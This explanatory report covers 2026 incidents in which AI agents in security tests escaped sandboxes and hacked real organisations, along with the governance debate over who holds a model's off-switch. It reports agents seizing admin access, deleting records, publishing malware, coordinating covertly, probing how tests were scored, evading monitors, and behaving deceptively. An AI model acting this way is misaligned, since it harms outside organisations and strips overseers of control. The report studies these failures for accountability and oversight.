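A developer can stop a model on its own servers without a special chip. During security tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Either company could have ended its tests at any time, but OpenAI began ending them six days after the main attack was over. Anthropic found its cases only when it searched old records, months after the first one occurred.

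### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release could hack. Both models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access to some systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

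METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

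OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to stop the agents sooner.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to the test | The staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded and taken over an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
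| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected intruders | Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems |
| 19 July | Another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC | Staff began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its test with the attack | OpenAI blocked the test from running again |
| 25 July | The investigation was continuing | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model |
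| 29 July | OpenAI found another version from the same family still running | OpenAI shut it down |

METR did not check OpenAI's account of its response, which was outside the scope of the investigation. The account is still fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent warnings it missed.

If OpenAI had ended the test on 27 June, it would probably have prevented the attack two weeks later. The on-call staff investigated the alert and knew that agents were using the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance in early July. It is unclear who could have overruled the staff's advice. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause or end a test.

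On 19 July, staff made the first stop five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets and gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. These agents could do a great deal of damage in an afternoon, so they needed a faster response than the same-day one that would be reasonable for many software faults.

Finding every copy took longer still. OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, but they found the last version six days later. A developer that runs many experiments at once can't be sure it has switched a model off unless it knows where each version is running.

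### When governments learned of the attack

Law enforcement heard about the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Reuters' sources, cited in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, said Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI approached it about the attack. OpenAI said Reuters' report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

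OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on the disclosure, according to a news report republished by the Office of Ted Lieu. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But when members of Congress asked OpenAI in August whether it had told any agency, the company named no agency in its answer, according to a follow-up letter from Representative Greg Casar (2026). California's incident-reporting law did not require a report, because it exempts this kind of test.

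### OpenAI's new monitoring

OpenAI has since expanded its use of programs that read its agents' written reasoning and check their actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to bypass security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

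OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The new rule about pausing may matter more than the extra alerts, because the staff received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would need a good reason to do that.

The monitoring had serious gaps at first. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using on 21 July. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that agents could avoid the monitoring in several ways and that the system had not covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every test of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

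### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that staff had identified three break-ins by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. Anthropic did not mention notifying any government before then.

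The first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth incident, which happened in January. Staff found it in August while collecting records for METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the setup had left it connected. The models behaved quite differently once they reached real systems:

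- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. It took user data and deleted records.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's own security software removed the package after about an hour.
- An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so the stop may have been luck.
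- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

Anthropic's staff did not stop any of these attacks while they were happening. The last case also suggests the simple precaution of giving a model a way to end a test that has gone wrong.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developer intends. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and found that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5, for example, still took harmful actions when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Disconnecting the test from the internet would have prevented the break-ins,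 but it would not have corrected this behaviour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring had largely overlooked tests run by outside partners. Anthropic paused those tests for unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted some high-risk training for several weeks. It also built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The initial stop is therefore automatic, and a person reviews it afterwards. A false alarm does little harm in a test but could do much more if the model were running a customer's business.

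The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, contained a similar incident within about an hour of discovering it. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems during a test. Agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 was involved. The institute was running the test itself, so it did not have to ask a developer to intervene. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic were much longer, but they are not directly comparable with the institute's hour, which excludes whatever the agents did before anyone noticed.

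### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. His office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these incidents were cyberattacks.

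OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new safeguards. Anthropic's incidents support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common. But OpenAI's record of the June alert helps Bonta's case, because it shows the company had a specific warning and continued.

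California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers a community. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total. The court might count far more violations, since the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. Even so, an order restricting OpenAI's tests would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

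No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, too late to help Hugging Face, but it can still influence how OpenAI runs later tests. It might also make other developers less willing to disclose accidents. METR raised a similar concern about its own investigation, writing that it had tried not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

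In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

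No government ordered this decision. It harmed customers much less than the June export order did, because nobody had yet built a product on the model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the company may have lost only a few weeks to the delay. Anthropic had made a smaller decision of the same kind in February, when it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards.

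These decisions show that developers will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but they are weaker evidence of what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development in dangerous circumstances.

A developer can still use a model internally after cancelling its release. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage in July.

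### Outside assessors inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, both companies agreed to let outsiders examine their work more closely. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like that of its own employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models.

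| Arrangement | What the outsiders may see | What they may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's August investigation at OpenAI | Records from 26 June to 13 July, over six days on site | Their findings, after OpenAI removed any non-public information it chose |
| METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents | Records from before and after the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information, for at least eight weeks | A separate, independent assessment |
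| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Reports that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Independent reports, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Casar complained that OpenAI had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" for the August investigation. The investigators could not examine the agents' activity in May or the 19 July break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR nevertheless said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report indicated otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

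According to The Decoder, METR says investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Rerunning a model lets investigators check whether a developer's explanation is right, as Anthropic did when it revised its own explanation.

Redactions can still leave the public without relevant evidence. In October METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Readers learned METR's opinion but could not judge those examples for themselves.

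The announced terms cover access and publication, and neither company has said that an assessor can order it to stop a model. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct. An assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI who saw a dangerous test could warn managers and later publish a report, but the managers would decide whether to end the test.

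### Whose order a model should obey

THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. The draft would require models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

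Microsoft's rule about failing a task addresses one cause of the July attack. METR found that the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. A model that reliably followed the rule would have reported that it could not finish. The rule about accepting shutdown would have helped less, because the people at OpenAI who could have stopped the agents did not try until 19 July.

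In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. It is difficult to decide who is authorised and how a model, or the system around it, can verify that. A password is not enough, because OpenAI's agents obtained administrator credentials in July, and a system that trusted anyone with those credentials might have mistaken an agent's command for a human's. The agents had also begun sending one another instructions such as "HOLD" and "STOP".

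A developer could make a model accept a stop order from almost anyone but let only a few people restart it. That would suit a laboratory test, where an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time. In a hospital, it would let a prankster or an attacker interrupt patients' care. The hospital would want only its own managers to be able to stop the model, but then a developer such as Microsoft might be unable to stop it after discovering a dangerous fault that the managers did not believe was real.

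## Arguments over who should have the final say

When a hospital or an army disagrees with the developer of a faulty model, one side's judgement has to count for more. In the disputes of 2026, some argued that the elected government should have the last word. Others would give it to the developer, or to legislatures and courts, or would divide control so that nobody has it alone.

### The elected government

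At their meeting in February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms of the Pentagon's operational decisions or object to individual uses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). His supporters' main argument is accountability, because voters can remove a president who wages war badly but not the head of a company that supplies the army. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that radar, jet engines and GPS all came from private industry without a corporate veto over their military use.

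In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, Michael argued that Congress writes the laws, the president signs them and agencies work out the details, so it is "not democratic" for a company to add its own policies on top. He still wanted guardrails, provided they suited military work.

A supplier that could block part of an operation would also disrupt unity of command, the military principle that each operation has one commander so that troops do not get conflicting orders. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block Pentagon blacklist*, 2026).

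This is a strong argument against a company that wants to approve operations one at a time. It is weaker against a limit both sides agreed to beforehand, because a commander can plan around a known limit. Many such limits would still make planning difficult. Amodei was defending two standing limits, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) thinks a company that enters the defence market gives up the right to set even standing limits on the use of its technology. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, argues that a firm cannot sell itself as indispensable and then decide when the country may use its technology. Thayer, also of AFPI, calls such control a "private veto over lawful operations". But the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits when it first deployed Claude,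 so the company was keeping to the original terms.

### Why the law may be too weak a limit

If the government may do anything lawful with a model, people's protection depends on what the law forbids. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups in support of Anthropic, argues that the law forbids too little. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain records from communications companies, but it does not cover purchases from data brokers. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged that it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data.

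The executive branch also interprets the law, sometimes in secret. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every American phone call under a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. Its lawyers reasoned that any of the records might become useful later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, other government lawyers secretly approved warrantless wiretapping, and the public did not see their reasoning until years later. Under an all-lawful-uses clause, the Pentagon could presumably rely on a similar opinion that the developer had never read.

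Human employees have been a further check on governments, because soldiers and officials can refuse an illegal order or report it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that an automated drone army might carry out orders that trained people would reject. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this worry in detail. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, but a leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their cooperation.

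A government could use surveillance to remove opponents before they organise. In a January 2026 essay that the ACLU and CDT quote, Amodei wrote that it was "frighteningly plausible" that a government could draw up a list of everyone who disagrees with it.

These are good reasons to want a check on the executive, but they do not establish that a company should provide it. Michael could answer that if the surveillance laws are out of date, Congress should change them.

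### The developer

Developers claim the right to set limits partly because they know how their models fail. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’* (2026), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the technology "fails in unpredictable ways" and hoped Anthropic was asking the Pentagon how to use it safely. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that companies' safety policies are often more detailed and technically grounded than people assume. It also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to machines. If a contract allows almost any use, operators may gradually stop checking the model's answers, even where a human officially makes the decision.

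Developers also argue that they are free not to sell. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) describes the dispute as essentially a procurement disagreement, in which the military decides what to buy, companies decide what to sell and on what conditions, and either side can walk away. Castro is a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations. He notes that several robot makers have publicly pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose machines, and that defence contractors in other fields routinely set safety standards and operating limits. He warns that if the government makes companies give up all their conditions, some will leave the market and others will remove safeguards to stay in it.

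A developer's expertise justifies some limits better than others. Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about how often Claude misidentifies things, which is relevant to autonomous weapons, but it has no special knowledge of how much surveillance a democracy should accept. Reliability matters in surveillance too. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. However, Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance does not depend on such errors.

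Anthropic also chose which uses of Claude to oppose. According to press reports that the two groups cite, the company did not object to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information may include Americans' messages to foreigners whom the government is watching. A legislature that made the same choice would have to defend it to voters, whereas Anthropic's managers answer mainly to the company's owners and board.

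The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* makes the broader case against private control, arguing that a democratic state has a legitimacy companies lack because it exists to serve all its people and answers to them. Models that help build their own successors might also turn one developer's small lead into a permanent one. Even a handful of developers would then have an unacceptable amount of power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it might be better if governments built artificial general intelligence themselves. That would put the developer under an elected government, but also remove one of the few outsiders able to refuse the government's demands.

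How much a developer's refusal matters depends on its rivals. Owen Daniels, also of Georgetown's center, told PBS that Anthropic had limited bargaining power because Meta, Google and xAI were willing to accept all lawful uses. If the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal keeps the company from taking part in surveillance but does little to protect the people being watched. The refusal would protect them much better if Anthropic were the only supplier, but its managers would then be making national policy, which is harder to justify democratically.

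### Legislatures and courts

Castro thinks neither Hegseth nor Amodei should have decided the question. He wants Congress to set limits on military AI in statute, and the Pentagon to publish detailed rules on human control and auditing. He would leave the Pentagon final authority over lawful uses but let developers build in safeguards as a backup. A contractual limit lasts only as long as the company can withstand pressure to drop it, whereas a statute would bind every supplier.

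Michael's own argument supports much of this, since he says Congress should make the rules. In his June essay, Amodei also asks Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data for mass analysis and to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Europe has the same gap. The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) notes that a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, because the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for defence.

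Legislatures are slow, however. Congress can take several years to pass one law, while AI models, by Amodei's account, took four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. A 40-year-old privacy statute still governs records from technologies its drafters never saw. Slowness is less of a problem for a simple prohibition, such as a ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, than for detailed safety standards that a new model might make obsolete.

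Courts can act faster, but only when someone brings them a case. ACLU and CDT describe how the government blocks challenges to secret surveillance. The government argues that the people suing lack standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they cannot show it ever watched them. If that fails, it claims that a trial would reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge for lack of standing in 2013, and a federal appeals court ended Wikimedia's case against the National Security Agency on state secrets grounds in 2021. Agencies have also hidden the origin of evidence from criminal defendants by creating a second, less controversial trail to it.

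Anthropic could sue in March because Trump and Hegseth had announced its punishment publicly. If Claude analysed someone's location history on a classified network, that person would probably never find out, and neither would Anthropic. To enforce a law against such surveillance, Congress would need someone with a security clearance and access to the records who could report violations to a court without waiting for a victim to complain.

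### Divided control

Amodei's June essay rejects sole control by either side. He fears that AI will become so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". States have armies and police, but companies have also taken over state functions, and he cites the East India Company as an example.

He proposes different checks for each:

- Outside evaluators would have to test the most powerful models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, but only over those dangers and with protection against political favouritism.
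- Fully autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts and legislation as well as to commanders. A legal review panel or the courts might hold an "off switch" for them.
- Companies would divide power internally. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission, though the company designed that check itself.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also distrust both developers and governments. A head of state could have an obedient AI workforce, and a developer's executives could secretly train models to be loyal to them. Such a model might pass an army's security tests and later turn against the government. A small group in a company or a government might also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan a takeover. The researchers recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules against using AI in a coup, and access to advanced models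 for several institutions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Audits and wider access would protect against a rogue developer, and built-in rules against coups would protect against a rogue president. A clause permitting all lawful uses need not conflict with such rules, because a coup is illegal. The two could still conflict if the president's lawyers declared the operation lawful and the model refused anyway.

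Critics of divided control can point out that it blurs responsibility. If a panel, a company and a ministry can each stop a weapon, each may leave a difficult decision to the others. A commander with 90 seconds to intercept a missile has no time to consult any of them. An enemy who forged a judge's order might also disarm a whole force. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the rules he proposes. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance, since a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small one. That suspicion justifies examining the testing rules closely, but it has little bearing on his proposal for courts to control autonomous weapons.

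### An illustration with two holders

An example with invented numbers shows what dividing control can achieve. Suppose a developer and a government agency both watch a model. Each fails to order a stop 20% of the time when the model is dangerous, and orders one 5% of the time when it is safe. Assume at first that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

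Suppose the developer and the government each independently stop a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. If either can stop a model alone, they miss a dangerous one only when both fail to act, which happens 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20), and they needlessly stop a safe one 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). If both must agree, they miss a dangerous model 36% of the time (1 − 0.80 × 0.80) and needlessly stop a safe one 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

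The better rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose the pair faces 1,000 decisions, of which 10 involve a dangerous model. If either may order a stop, they will on average miss 0.4 dangerous models and halt about 97 safe ones. If both must agree, they will miss 3.6 dangerous models and halt about 2.5 safe ones. Letting either act prevents 3.2 misses but causes about 94 more needless stops, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 29 times as much harm as a needless stop.

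A model that could help someone start a pandemic easily meets that condition, while one that sometimes gives bad tax advice probably doesn't. Missile defence is harder to judge because both mistakes can kill. Stopping the system needlessly might let a missile through, and failing to stop it when necessary might let it shoot down an airliner.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an agency may have to rely on the developer's own tests. Suppose that a flawed report misleads both parties in 10% of dangerous cases, and that in the remaining cases each misses the danger independently about 11% of the time. Each still misses 20% overall, but half of those errors now have a common cause. Splitting the needless stops in the same way gives these results:

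| Who can stop the model (invented numbers) | Dangerous model keeps running | Safe model stops needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One party alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either party, independent errors | 4% | 9.75% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 36% | 0.25% |
| Either party, half of errors shared | 11.1% | 7.4% |
| Both must agree, half of errors shared | 28.9% | 2.6% |

Shared errors make two holders of the off-switch behave more like one. If half of their errors are shared, letting either party act misses almost three times as many dangerous models as it would with independent errors, and requiring agreement causes ten times as many needless stops. If all their errors were shared, both rules would have a 20% miss rate and a 5% rate of needless stops, so the second holder would add nothing. A second holder is therefore most useful if it has its own evidence, which is a good argument for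 letting outside evaluators run the models themselves.

Pressure has a similar effect. Suppose either party may stop a model, but the government threatens to ruin the developer for stopping one the government wants to keep using. In 16% of dangerous cases (0.80 × 0.20), only the developer orders a stop. If the developer yields in half of these cases, the share of dangerous models that keep running rises from 4% to 12%. If it always yields, the share is 20%, the same as if only the government could stop the model. The developer would also drop some needless stops, which is a small benefit.

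If a shutdown requires both the developer and the government to agree, a government that can force the developer's consent will stop safe models 5% of the time instead of 0.25%. In 2026 the US government had several ways to apply such pressure, including Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. A developer can also pressure a government by threatening to withdraw a model that the army cannot replace.

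### Stopping a model and compelling its use

All these figures concern decisions to stop a model. A power to compel its use would change the result, because whoever had it could override anyone else's decision to stop. In the example, when either party can stop the model, a dangerous one keeps running 4% of the time. If the government could order the developer to turn the model back on whenever the two disagreed, that would rise back to 20%.

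A government that stops using a model also places a different burden on the developer than one that compels the developer to supply it. In March, Judge Lin said the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, The Daily Beast reported. Anthropic would then have lost a customer but kept its product and principles, whereas the Defense Production Act might have required it to supply something it thought unsafe. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in Trump's White House, told Reason (2026) that Title I of the Act is a "straightforwardly Soviet power" to command production. Castro also distinguishes declining to buy from coercion, and he counts the threatened supply-chain-risk designation as coercion.

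A mistaken stop is often easier to reverse than a mistaken order to act, because someone can switch a model back on but nobody can undo an air strike or make an agency forget what it has learned about a protester. This is a reason to let more people stop a model than can compel its use. The argument does not hold when people need a service immediately, as Ukrainian troops needed Starlink near Kherson.

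The distinction also weakens when the other side has no substitute, because a threat to stop then works like a command. A developer could tell an army that depends on its model to change its policy or lose the model. Hegseth's ultimatum used the threat of exclusion the same way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that armies buy from several suppliers, which makes an army harder to threaten but also makes any one developer's refusal easier to ignore.

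The off-switch that Amodei suggests for courts would let a judge stop an AI system but not order it to act. For example, a judge could halt an autonomous weapon that someone had turned on protesters. If the judge was wrong to halt it, police or soldiers would have to do the weapon's work themselves, and they could still refuse an illegal order.
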